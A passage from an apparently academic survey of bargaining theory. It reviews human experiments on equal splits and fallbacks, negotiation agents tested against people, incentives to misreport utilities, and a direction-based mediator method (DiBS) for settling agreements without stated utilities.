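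When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, agreements again moved towards equal money, on average 71% to 86% of the way there from equal chips. People seem to equalize money when they can see it, and otherwise to equalize whatever they are dividing. An agent that follows the egalitarian rule in its own reward units may have a partner who is equalizing something else, such as turns or points on the screen.

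Roth and Malouf also tested what people do when equal shares would waste tickets. In one game, player 1 could receive up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither limit depended on what the other received. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one agreed on 30 each. In another game, the players had 90 tickets to divide, and player 2 could receive at most 40. Ten of 19 pairs agreed on 50 and 40, one agreed on 40 each, four chose something else and four failed to agree. People's agreements therefore fit the leximin version of the egalitarian solution better than the version that requires equal gains. The Nash solution predicts the same outcomes as leximin in both games, so these results don't distinguish between the two.

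### A better fallback buys little

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, gave the two players different fallbacks. They had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, almost all students, play owners of imaginary chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, using a chat box freely, and each player earned money for the eggs their hens laid. The 12 treatments varied the eggs per hen, taxes on large incomes, and the hens each player kept if there was no deal. Players could see both farms' details and had a new partner each round.

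When the farms were identical, 90% of pairs split the hens equally. When one farm's hens laid twice as many eggs and both fallbacks were 30 hens, most agreements gave the more productive farm 50 hens and the other 100, so each earned 100. This repeats the poker-chip result with anonymous partners in two countries.

The treatments with unequal fallbacks distinguish between solutions that earlier experiments could not separate. In one, A's hens lay two eggs each and B's lay one, and without a deal A keeps 90 hens and B keeps 30. A's fallback is therefore worth 180 eggs and B's is worth 30. The comparison here also adds two rules. Equal division gives both players the same earnings, whatever their fallbacks. "Deal-me-out" does the same unless a player would end up below its fallback, in which case that player gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest.

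| Rule | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 100 | 100 |
| Deal-me-out | 180 | 60 |
| Egalitarian | 200 | 50 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 210 | 45 |
| Utilitarian, with neither player below its fallback | 240 | 30 |

All four bargaining solutions give A at least its fallback, but 52% of the agreements in this treatment gave one player less than its fallback. The usual theory rules out such agreements from the start. Kalai and Smorodinsky, for instance, disregard them because, they argue, the two players could not both agree to them.

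How often players accepted equality depended on its price. In the treatments where equal earnings cost the stronger player 17% of its fallback, 32% of agreements were equal. At a cost of 44%, about 19% were equal, and at 62% none were. Navarro and Veszteg then compared each rule with all the agreements in all 12 treatments:

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements it predicts exactly |
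|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |

Equal division exactly predicts more agreements than any other rule, but it misses by a wide margin when it is wrong. Deal-me-out does well on both measures. It uses the fallback as a floor, not as the point from which to measure gains. An agent could treat the maximin values the same way, as suggested in an earlier section. The ranking depends partly on the choice of treatments, since several rules make the same prediction in some of them. Navarro and Veszteg also did not include the utilitarian solution. In a repeat with 84 new participants, who divided tokens instead of hens, deal-me-out was again closest to the agreements.

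Fallbacks have some effect. In most treatments, one more hen in a player's fallback raised that player's share of the deal by less than a tenth of a hen. In the treatments where equal earnings would leave someone below their fallback, the effect was about 0.3 of a hen. Navarro and Veszteg report that Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), who studied both free negotiation and a game of simultaneous demands, estimated an effect of about 0.35. In the grid game, the effect was about 0.5 under the egalitarian and Nash solutions, so a 20-point rise in A's fallback gained A about ten points. At the rates measured in people, the same rise would gain A between one and seven points.

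Unequal fallbacks also made failure to agree more common. Almost all pairs with identical farms reached a deal, but in the five treatments where equal earnings clashed with a fallback, 77% to 87% did. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the better fallback opened with an offer that would have left both players better off than no deal but gave itself more, and the other player would not accept less than its partner. A proposal can therefore satisfy all of Nash's axioms and still not lead to a deal.

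### When equality lowers the total

Most bargaining experiments use a fixed sum of money, so an equal split doesn't reduce the total. In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) instead gave pairs two or three contracts to choose from, so choosing equality could lower the total. The 112 participants each faced 22 such choices, with two minutes to chat and agree, and earned nothing from a choice if they didn't agree. The concert game has the same structure if we treat its payoffs as dollars. The Stravinsky contract pays each player $2, and the Bach contract pays one player $4 and the other $1.

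Almost everyone chose the equal contract when it also had the largest total. As its total fell behind that of the unequal contracts, fewer pairs chose it, and in some cases more than half of the pairs settled on an unequal contract. Raising the larger payoff in an unequal contract made that contract more popular, even though the payoffs became more unequal. Most pairs avoided the equal contract when another contract was better for both players. This fits the ticket games, where few pairs wasted tickets for the sake of equality.

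These results are evidence against a strictly egalitarian rule, but they do not establish the utilitarian one, because the Nash solution also moves away from equality when one player can gain a lot while the other loses little. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution explains everything they saw.

Their participants also found a version of turn-taking. Suppose the concert example had a third contract that pays 1 and 4. A fair lottery between the two unequal contracts would give each player 2.5 on average, more than the 2 each gets from the equal contract. In games of this kind, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors through the chat box to decide who would get the larger payoff, and losers almost always complied even though nothing obliged them to. Pairs with only one unequal contract almost never used this method, although they could have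 held a lottery between that contract and the equal one. People seem more willing to randomize between mirror-image contracts than to use a lottery to reach a point partway along an asymmetric frontier, such as the Nash target for the original concert game, (3, 1.5).

The same experiment also gave evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that axiom, a pair that picks the equal contract out of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. In most comparisons, more pairs chose the equal contract when it lay between two unequal ones than when there was only one alternative. Earlier results from the capped dollar and from Navarro and Veszteg's taxes had seemed to support the axiom. The taxes barely changed agreements unless they made the usual deal impossible. Galeotti and colleagues call the capped dollar a weak test because the equal split also gave the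 highest total payoff and had no serious alternative.

### Three readings of an equal split

People may divide money equally because they dislike earning different amounts. They may also be self-interested and need a division that each expects the other to accept, and equal money is the most conspicuous one. Or they may want to share the benefit equally and believe that money measures benefit. The differences matter to a designer because each explanation predicts a different reaction to an unequal proposal. People who dislike inequality will resist it, those who only want to coordinate may accept it once it becomes the established pattern, and those who use money to measure benefit may accept it if the poorer partner gets more.

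The chicken farms give the clearest evidence of a **dislike of inequality**. A self-interested player whose fallback is worth 180 without any coordination has no reason to accept a deal worth 100, yet some players accepted such deals. Pressure from the other player may have contributed, since more than half of the deals below someone's fallback came from pairs in which the weaker player had opened by proposing equal earnings. The falling share of equal deals also shows that players will give up only so much to avoid inequality.

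The preference for equal money also seems to be stronger in the player who stands to lose from inequality. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how agreements depend on what each player knows. In their lottery game, one player could win $20 and the other $5. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If the $20 player had been eager to even things out, that player's knowledge should have had a similar effect. Equal money appears to be a claim that the disadvantaged player makes and the other player finds hard to reject.

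**Coordination** has support from the same experiment. Disagreement was more common when players did not know whether their partner knew their prize, as we would expect if agreement depends on what each thinks the other will accept. Roth and Schoumaker then manipulated expectations and found that bargainers who expected different outcomes got different payoffs. In their thought experiment, someone bargains many times against the experimenters' secret helpers, who always let this person have 80% of the money. A new partner who knows this history would take a serious risk by demanding more than 20%, even though the game itself favours neither side. The compromise effect in the contract experiment also supports coordination, because the equal contract paid the same whether or not it lay in the middle.

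But players don't equalise every quantity they can see. Roth and Schoumaker also describe a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, who stated the lottery prizes in chips. When players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth, they divided the tickets equally despite the difference in chips. When they knew the money values, they again moved towards equal money. Both kinds of information allowed the same arguments and offers, so players must have had some other reason to treat money differently from chips. It could have been a norm, a habit, or a belief about what money is worth to people.

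The idea that people treat **money as a measure of benefit** remains largely untested. Testing it would require partners who visibly differ in how much a dollar helps them, but most participants in these experiments were students. *Independent utility scaling and the Nash bargaining model* (Nydegger, 1977) repeated the earlier experiment and measured each player's utility separately. This matches Nash's model more closely, but such scales don't show whether one player benefits more than the other. The lottery experiments don't settle the question either. They show that people consider more than the numbers in Nash's model, but people would do that whether they cared about equal money or equal benefit.

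### Bargaining with machines

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) describes an agent that aims for the egalitarian solution when it bargains with people. The agent sells a used car. The seller cannot accept less than $12,500, the buyer cannot pay more than $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. At each turn, a language model suggests five plausible offers. A search then looks ahead through possible replies, using a neural network trained by self-play to judge positions. The reward in training is the smaller of the two players' gains, negated if the agent got less than its egalitarian share. This trains the agent to aim for an equal split but to prefer errors in its own favour.

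Thirty people each bargained with this agent and with GPT-4:

| Seller | Average price | Average difference between the two gains | Rating as a negotiator (out of 5) | Rating as human-like (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | $610 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Egalitarian agent | $13,032 | $300 | 4.10 | 3.93 |

The agent halved the inequality, and the ratings barely changed. GPT-4 had been conceding most of the surplus to the buyer, so the new agent mainly did better for its own side. The result shows that an agent can steer people towards a chosen price without seeming less human, but not that people prefer the egalitarian solution, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also pick $13,000 here and every price in the range gives the same total surplus. The buyers also did not know the seller's limit, so they could not tell whether a price split the surplus equally.

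Two details of the study affect how far we can rely on it. First, Shea and Yu removed conversations in which the agent's software misread or misstated a price, and those in which a person walked away from a profitable deal. Only GPT-4 had conversations removed for the second reason, which is mildly encouraging for the egalitarian agent, but a designer needs to know about refusals. Second, on its last turn the egalitarian agent offers $12,600 or accepts any better price, so a buyer who learned this could hold out for nine tenths of the surplus. Shea and Yu prove that the expected outcome is egalitarian under strong conditions, including that the partner's own target satisfies symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity. By Kalai's theorem, this comes close to assuming that the partner is already egalitarian.

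*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with machines in a richer game, where three players trade coloured chips and each knows only its own values for the colours. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with language models and with a Bayesian program. The program estimates the other players' values from their decisions and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

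Qian and colleagues score each group by its total gain, as a share of the largest total that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. That maximum is in effect the utilitarian solution, restricted to outcomes where nobody loses. In the games with three colours, people reached 59% of the maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%. The Bayesian programs reached 74% to 80%, depending on the version of the game.

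People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave its partners a large part of the gain, and other copies usually accepted them. People made offers that looked more even-handed, but their partners rejected them more often. The Bayesian programs made selfish offers that were often rejected, yet they achieved the largest totals. A utilitarian score is therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept how an agent shares the gains. The study did not test this directly, because people traded only with people and each kind of machine traded only with its own kind.

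### From one deal to many rounds

Nearly all of these bargains were between people who met once or could not know whether they would meet again. They are good evidence about how people react to a first proposal.

Laboratory experiments are weaker evidence about which target a pair could sustain. A deal in the laboratory is usually binding once both players accept it, and the experimenters fix what happens if they don't. In a repeated game, a player who accepts less than its fallback can back out in the next round, so deals that sacrifice 17% or 44% of a fallback might not last. On the other hand, the weaker player can keep refusing unequal offers, and the stronger player has to live with the result for longer.

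One-off bargains also cannot show whether people judge equality within a round or over many rounds. This matters in the grid game, where payoffs can be equal only on average. People's successful use of rock-paper-scissors suggests that they can accept an unequal result from a fair procedure. But rock-paper-scissors decides the outcome immediately, whereas turn-taking depends on trust, as in the block game.

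If expectations sustain themselves, as Roth and Schoumaker found, the outcome of a long interaction may also depend heavily on its first few rounds. A partner used to 42 points per round might see the equal-earnings target as a loss, even though they would have proposed it at the start.

An incident in Paris shows how readily people think in terms of future rounds. In the treatment with identical farms, one participant got 130 of the 150 hens by persuading a partner that they could "re-catch later on" and even out their payoffs. The partner accepted 20 hens, ten fewer than the fallback, even though the experimenters assigned new anonymous partners every round, which made the promise worthless. The same offer would have been an ordinary proposal to take turns if the two players had been going to meet again.

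## Which solution suits a person whose utilities are unknown?

An agent that plays with a person can see the points or the money, but not what they are worth to that person. It may not know the unit of the person's utility, which it would need in order to compare the person's gains with its own. It may not know the curvature, meaning where the middling outcomes lie between the worst and the best. The person's fallback may be private, and so may the ideal payoff, because the agent can't tell which plan the person would like most. The four solutions need different parts of this information:

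| Solution | Common unit | Curvature | Fallback | Ideal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Needed | How much the person loses for each point the agent gains | Only to set a floor | Not needed |
| Egalitarian | Needed | How large the person's gain is at each outcome | Needed | Not needed |
| Nash | Not needed | By what percentage the person's gain changes between nearby outcomes | Needed | Not needed |
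| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Not needed | What fraction of the ideal gain each outcome provides | Needed | Needed |

A person could supply the percentage that the Nash solution needs by answering a question about risk. Suppose the agent is player 1 in the concert game and the person is player 2, and they take equal turns. The agent asks for the highest risk of the arrangement collapsing that the person would accept in return for moving one more evening in ten to Stravinsky. With the payoffs in the original table, the move raises the person's average from 1.5 to 1.6, so the answer is 1/16, because 15/16 of 1.6 is 1.5. The agent would accept the same risk to move one more evening in ten to Bach, which raises its average from 3 to 3.2. Equal turns are the Nash solution because the two answers match.

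Scale invariance only removes the need to know the unit of the person's utilities. Suppose the agent knows only that the person prefers Stravinsky to Bach and Bach to an evening apart. We can set Stravinsky at 1 and an evening apart at 0, but Bach could have any value *b* between them. The table gives the share of evenings that each solution assigns to Bach. The solutions in the last two columns also depend on the unit, so those columns use the one in the original table, where Stravinsky is worth 2 to each player.

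| Value of Bach to the person (*b*) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The Nash share is *b*/(2 − 2*b*), up to a maximum of 1, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky share is 1/(3 − 2*b*). As *b* changes, the Nash solution moves across most of the frontier, so an agent that is sure of the fallback and the ideal payoff but unsure of *b* risks less in this game with Kalai–Smorodinsky than with Nash. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions in this table don't depend on *b*, only on the unit. If Stravinsky were worth 8 to the person and *b* were 0.5, the egalitarian solution would be Bach every night and the utilitarian solution would be Stravinsky every night.

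### Why a ranking is not enough

People often find it easier to rank outcomes than to put numbers on them. But Shapley proved in the late 1960s that with two players, a bargaining rule that depends only on how each player ranks the possible payoffs cannot be both efficient and symmetric.

Kıbrıs demonstrates this with a problem in which two players' payoffs add up to 1 on the frontier and both get 0 if they disagree. Suppose player 1's payoff *u* is replaced with √*u*, and player 2's payoff *v* with 1 − √(1 − *v*). Neither change affects how a player ranks the outcomes. On the frontier *v* is 1 − *u*, so player 2's new payoff is 1 − √*u*, and the new payoffs again add up to 1. The new problem is identical to the original, so any rule must choose the same pair of payoffs in both.

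But a rule that depends only on rankings must also choose the same physical outcome as before, and the outcome that used to give each player 0.5 now gives them 0.71 and 0.29. Only the points that the change does not move, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), can meet both requirements. The rule must therefore choose disagreement or give everything to one player.

The obstacle arises only with two players. Safra and Samet describe Shapley's construction for three players in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*. It starts at the disagreement point and finds the only new point where returning any one player to their old payoff, while the other two keep their new ones, gives an outcome on the frontier. Repeating this step leads to an efficient and symmetric outcome. Safra and Samet extend the method to larger groups, but an agent with only one partner cannot use it.

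De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, explains why the Nash solution is consistent with Shapley's theorem, even though preferences among gambles are also only a ranking. A ranking of gambles contains more information than a ranking of certain outcomes. Someone with a *b* of 0.25, for example, is indifferent between Bach for certain and a one-in-four chance of Stravinsky with an evening apart otherwise. Shapley's theorem covers rules whose only input is a set of payoff numbers, without any indication of which numbers describe attitudes to gambles.

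De Clippel instead states Nash's axioms in terms of goods, lotteries and preferences. These axioms again lead to the Nash solution if we also require that preferences over unavailable outcomes make no difference. De Clippel also points out that curvature doesn't matter when players can choose lotteries over only three outcomes: nothing for either, a prize for the first alone, and a prize for the second alone. This is because each player then wants only the highest chance of their own prize. The concert game also has three outcomes, but both concerts give something to both players, so *b* matters.

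Another way around the theorem is to use information about the options themselves. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) measures a policy's worth to a person by the share of all possible policies that the person ranks no higher. If one party's utility is 1 − *x* and the other's is √*x*, both become straight lines on this scale, and each party gives up exactly as much as the other gains. The measure uses only people's rankings, but it requires an agreed way to count policies. Suppose the hall offers one Bach programme and one Stravinsky programme, and the person prefers Stravinsky. Bach is worth 1/2 to the person, because it is one of two policies and the other ranks higher. If the hall adds nine more Bach programmes that the person likes equally, each Bach programme is worth 10/11, although the person's tastes have not changed.

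### Proceeding without the person's help

An agent can respond to unknown utilities in six main ways, which deal with different parts of the problem:

| Response | Unit | Curvature | Fallback | Ideal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat money or points as utility | Assumed | Assumed | Read from the payoffs | Read from the payoffs |
| Use a scale-invariant rule | Not needed | Still unknown | Still unknown | Still unknown, but Nash does not need it |
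| Average over a prior | Assumed | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| Ask | Gambles cannot reveal it | Learned, if the person is honest | Learned, if the person is honest | Learned, if the person is honest |
| Infer from choices | Gambles cannot reveal it | Learned slowly | Partly learned, from refusals | Partly learned |
| Offer a menu | Not needed to choose within it | Not needed to choose within it | The person can refuse | The person picks the best item |

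Most existing agents treat points as utility. S#, the program that Crandall and colleagues built, computes its strategies from the description of the game. The adapted tit-for-tat agents that Stastny and colleagues trained need to know their partner's rewards both in training and in play. The bargaining experiments give this approach some support, since people moved towards equal money once they could see the amounts. But if a point is worth only a tenth as much to the person as the agent's designer assumed, an equal split of points will give that person too little in every round, and the problem won't show up in any record of the points.

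A scale-invariant rule avoids that mistake but still allows another. An agent that applies the Nash solution and guesses that *b* is 0.5 will propose equal turns. If *b* is really 0.25, the person hears Bach three times as often as the Nash solution requires. Rausser and Simon's result implies that watching how the person handles everyday risks would not reliably correct the guess.

An agent with a prior over the possible values of *b* can maximize expected welfare, but this brings back the problem of the unit. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. If we set Stravinsky at 1 in both cases, choosing Bach on 50% of evenings maximizes the expected product of gains. If we instead set Bach at 1 in both cases, so that Stravinsky is worth 4 or 4/3, choosing Bach on 30% of evenings maximizes it. Both scales describe the same two possible people correctly. Although the Nash solution does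 not require comparing the person's utilities with the agent's, maximizing the expected product requires comparing utilities between the people this person might be.

Averaging the logarithm of the product avoids this, because changing the unit of utility then only adds a constant. The result is Bach on about 43.5% of evenings. Someone with a *b* of 0.25 would still have reason to complain, because the Nash solution for their actual tastes is Bach on 17% of evenings, and they hear more only because the agent thought they might like it.

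### Bargaining with private information

Economists model this situation by giving each player several possible "types", such as a person with a *b* of 0.25 or one with a *b* of 0.75. Each player knows their own type but has only probabilities for the other's. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's theory to such cases in 1972, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. They modeled the bargaining as an explicit game with fixed threats and kept only equilibria with a special kind of stability. They then used axioms to select one result from the payoffs of those equilibria and mixtures of those payoffs.

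Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) generalizes the Nash solution differently, as the smallest set of solutions that satisfies three axioms. One extends independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, random dictatorship, if the players could toss a coin, let the winner dictate the plan, and still get an efficient result, that result is a solution. The third, probability invariance, addresses the scaling problem with the prior. It treats the problem as unchanged if we double a type's probability and halve all its utilities, so only the product of the two matters.

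A plan must also give no type a reason to imitate another, which severely restricts the plans available in the concert game. Suppose the agent asks for *b* and then applies the Nash solution. A person whose *b* is 0.75 would get Bach every night by answering honestly, which is worth 0.75 to them. If they answered 0.25, they would get Bach on only one night in six, which is worth about 0.96. Everyone would therefore answer 0.25. No efficient menu of schedules can separate the two types, because both always choose the schedule with the least Bach.

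The agent can learn the person's type only by wasting evenings. It could offer a choice between Bach every night and a schedule with Stravinsky on three nights in four and an evening apart on the fourth. A person with a *b* of 0.75 is indifferent between the two, so is willing to take Bach. A person with a *b* of 0.25 prefers the other schedule. The choice reveals the person's type, but the second person and the agent then spend a quarter of their evenings apart.

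These difficulties change what counts as fair. Myerson's companion paper, *Cooperative games with incomplete information* (1984), presents a solution that is efficient and equitable when we compare people on "virtual utility" scales. Virtual utility adjusts a type's real utility for the problems caused when its treatment tempts other types to imitate it. The theory generalizes the Nash solution but brings back interpersonal comparison, although the problem itself determines the scales.

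The theory is demanding for an agent and a person who have just met, because they would have to agree on the possible types and their probabilities. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) shows that a simple two-stage bargaining game can lead to Myerson's solution as the frictions in bargaining disappear, but only where the private information becomes public or verifiable in time to carry out the agreement. Information about a person's fallback, such as an offer from another partner, might meet this condition, but information about how much they enjoy Bach is unlikely to.

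### Asking, and the incentive to misreport

In repeated play, an agent can ask about schedules instead of lotteries. It might offer a choice between going to Bach together every night and going to Stravinsky together on two nights in five, with the other three spent apart. Someone who finds these equally good has a *b* of 0.4. A few such questions would be enough for the concert game if people answered honestly, but they may not, because their answers affect what they get.

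Kıbrıs works through a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1. A country that wants to join the European Union prefers a high tariff, and the Union prefers a low one. Each side declares either a linear utility or a square-root utility, which implies risk aversion, and the Nash solution then sets the tariff:

| | Union declares linear | Union declares square root |
|---|---|---|
| **Country declares linear** | 0.50 | 0.67 |
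| **Country declares square root** | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each side does better by declaring a linear utility, whatever the other declares, so both hide their risk aversion and the tariff is 0.5. Doubling the declared utility changes nothing, because the Nash solution is scale invariant. Crawford and Varian (1979) established the general result in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When the two sides know each other's rankings and can lie only about the curvature of their utilities, each should declare the least risk-averse utility that fits its ranking. If they are dividing a single good, they get equal shares whatever their true utilities. An agent in this position gains nothing by asking about utilities, since it could have proposed an equal division at the start.

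This result depends on a limit to how far each side can misreport its utilities, which exists because everyone knows that nobody is risk loving. The concert game has no such limit. A person who prefers Stravinsky can claim that Bach is hardly better than staying at home, and the claim is consistent with their ranking. If the true *b* is 0.5, claiming a value close to 0 cuts the share of Bach from a half to almost nothing under the Nash solution, and to about a third under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

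The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both need a common unit of utility, and under either one people can gain by misreporting how much everything is worth to them. They gain by understating it under the egalitarian solution, because they then seem to be behind, and by overstating it under the utilitarian solution.

With several goods to divide, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied the game in which two players declare utilities and a bargaining solution divides the goods. Neither player has a single best lie any more, but for a large class of solutions, the equilibria in which both declare linear utilities lead to the same divisions as a market in which each player starts with half of each good, apart from a technical limit on purchases.

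In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2002) extended this result to players who bring their own goods, and to every solution that is Pareto optimal and leaves nobody below their fallback. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel found that such market divisions are also equilibria under relative utilitarianism.

These results suggest that the choice among the four solutions matters much less if both sides lie well enough, because different axioms then lead to the same outcome. But each player has to anticipate the other's lies, and Kıbrıs warns that other outcomes of the game may not even be Pareto optimal. Also, if the agent is designed to be honest, only the person would misreport.

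### Inferring utilities from choices

Choices are harder to fake than answers because a person who refuses a good deal has to go without it. An agent could therefore propose different schedules, record which ones the person accepts, and estimate the utilities that would explain those choices. A patient person could still refuse good offers early on to appear hard to please.

A more basic difficulty arises when the data are bargaining outcomes. *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) considers records of how people divided money when nothing is known about their utilities. It shows that if the disagreement point is fixed and the same for both players, any record that fits the Nash solution also fits the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions.

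The same division can fit several bargaining solutions, depending on player 2's utility function. Suppose player 1 gets two thirds of a dollar and player 2 gets one third, both would get nothing if they disagreed, and player 1's utility equals the money received. This division is the Nash solution if player 2's utility is the square root of their share, the egalitarian solution if it is twice their share, and the utilitarian solution if it is about 1.15 times the square root of their share. An agent that assumed one of these solutions would learn a utility function that fits the data perfectly but might be wrong.

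Records of a person's choices under different fallbacks might separate the explanations, but an agent can rarely change what its partner would have without it. The person's sense of fairness also affects the record. Someone may reject a larger payoff because the agent would get even more. If the agent interprets this as low utility from the money and then applies the egalitarian solution, it compensates the person for disliking inequality as though they benefited less from the money.

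### Letting the person choose

An agent that knows its own payoffs can avoid estimating the person's by offering several efficient plans and letting the person choose. This works well when the agent is indifferent among the plans. For example, if it doesn't care which nights of the week the concerts fall on, the person can pick the nights and gain without making the agent worse off.

On the frontier of the concert game, however, no two plans give the agent the same payoff. A person with a free choice would pick Stravinsky every night. The agent therefore has to set a minimum payoff for itself, and the person will then pick the plan that gives the agent exactly that minimum. Choosing the minimum is the original bargaining problem again, so the agent can use a menu to find an efficient plan for a given division of the gains, but not to settle the division.

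S# reverses the procedure. The person can propose a plan, and the program's aspiration level serves as the minimum. Crandall and colleagues tested versions of the program in three studies with 220 people. In the last study, 66 people played three repeated games with S# or with each other. Mutual cooperation was about twice as common when players could exchange messages, both between two people and between a person and S#. This is good evidence for letting a person make proposals, but weaker evidence about unknown utilities, because the aspiration level and the measure of success were both in points.

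### A mediator that asks only for directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, propose a method that never asks how much anything is worth. A mediator describes a plan as a list of numbers, such as the share of a fund to invest in each stock, and asks each party which way it would most like the numbers to move. The method, called DiBS, has four steps:

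1. The mediator finds each party's ideal plan, by asking for it or by searching with simple comparisons.
2. From some starting plan, the mediator asks each party for its preferred direction of change.
3. It multiplies each direction by the distance from the current plan to that party's ideal, adds the results, and moves the plan a small step that way.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, with smaller and smaller moves, until the plan settles.

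In symbols, the new plan is *x* + α Σ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ*‖ *g*ᵢ(*x*), where *x* is the current plan, *x*ᵢ* is party *i*'s ideal, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is an arrow of length 1 in the direction party *i* prefers, and α is the step size.

The distances in the third step are essential. Suppose two parties must choose a number between 0 and 1, and one wants 0 and the other wants 1. If the mediator added arrows of equal length, they would cancel everywhere, and the plan would stay wherever it started. When each arrow's length is the distance to that party's choice, a plan at 0.8 is pulled towards 0 with a strength of 0.8 and towards 1 with a strength of 0.2. If α is 0.25, the plan moves to 0.65, then to 0.575, and eventually settles at 0.5.

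The DiBS result doesn't depend on curvature, because directions contain no information about it. Suppose each party's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, and disagreement gives each a loss of 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are then both 0.5. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, it ranks the plans the same way, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. The parties would give the mediator the same directions in both cases, so DiBS would stay at 0.5. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method limited to directions can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every problem.

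DiBS provably settles only where no small change would benefit everyone. The outcome is symmetric between the parties, and it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the process has only one possible resting point. The proof that the process settles from any starting plan assumes that costs are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they rise at an increasing rate with distance from the ideal.

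DiBS depends only on rankings and is both symmetric and efficient under these conditions. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem because DiBS measures distances between plans, and a plan's description is not part of a payoff. The common unit comes from the mediator's description of the plans rather than from the parties' utilities. If the mediator in the example recorded the square of the number instead of the number itself, DiBS would choose the plan where the square is 0.5, so the number would be about 0.71. Using DiBS therefore still requires someone to decide which description makes equal distances fair.

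#### Tests of the method

Gupta and colleagues ran two experiments with simulated parties. In the first, ten agents in two groups chose positions on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other. DiBS gave an arrangement similar to those of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, although the costs were not convex. When the experimenters squared the size of one group's costs, the other two solutions shifted heavily in that group's favour, but DiBS did not.

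The second experiment replaced directions with comparisons, in which a party says only which of two plans it prefers. Existing algorithms can estimate a direction from many such answers. Simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk divided a fund among 5 to 50 stocks. Even with very few comparisons, the typical result was closer to the plan DiBS reached with exact directions than the starting plan was. Accuracy improved with more comparisons, and more stocks required more comparisons. The tests allowed up to 1,000 steps, with 1 to 10,000 comparisons per investor at each step. A person would not answer that many questions, so a practical version would need to work with a few dozen answers or learn from choices the person makes anyway.

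#### Could it work in repeated play?

The method suits schedules because the agent can describe a schedule by the share of rounds in which the players use each plan. The agent can also let the person try a slightly different schedule for a few rounds before asking which was better. But the method's guarantees don't apply to schedules. Gupta and colleagues assume strong convexity, which average payoffs lack because they change at a constant rate as the shares change. They also assume that the efficient plans lie inside the range of possible plans, whereas the players' favourite schedules in the concert and grid games are at its ends.

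With only two plans to mix, DiBS still settles, but always at the midpoint between the two ideals. In the concert game, the players take equal turns for every value of *b*. In the grid game, B steps aside in half of the rounds, which gives A 58.6 points and B 16.1. Under the egalitarian and Nash solutions, B steps aside in about a tenth of the rounds. DiBS ignores fallbacks, so it would propose the same split even if B could get 20 points elsewhere, and B would refuse. An agent would have to check the proposal against the person's fallback separately, and the person may have reason to misstate it.

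The method protects against people who exaggerate how strongly they feel, but not against those who exaggerate what they want. If one party's ideal is 0 and the other's is 0.7, the plan settles at 0.35. The second party can move it to 0.5, closer to its true ideal, by claiming an ideal of 1. In repeated play with a person, the agent would usually be both the mediator and one of the parties, so the person would have similar doubts about the agent's stated ideal.

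Asking a person which direction they prefer is more useful when a plan has several features that matter differently to the two players. If the players are choosing the nights, the hall and the length of the programme as well as the composer, the person can say "earlier" or "shorter" without putting a value on either. The agent can then make the changes that barely lower its own utility and leave the choice of composer to a rule that takes the fallbacks into account.
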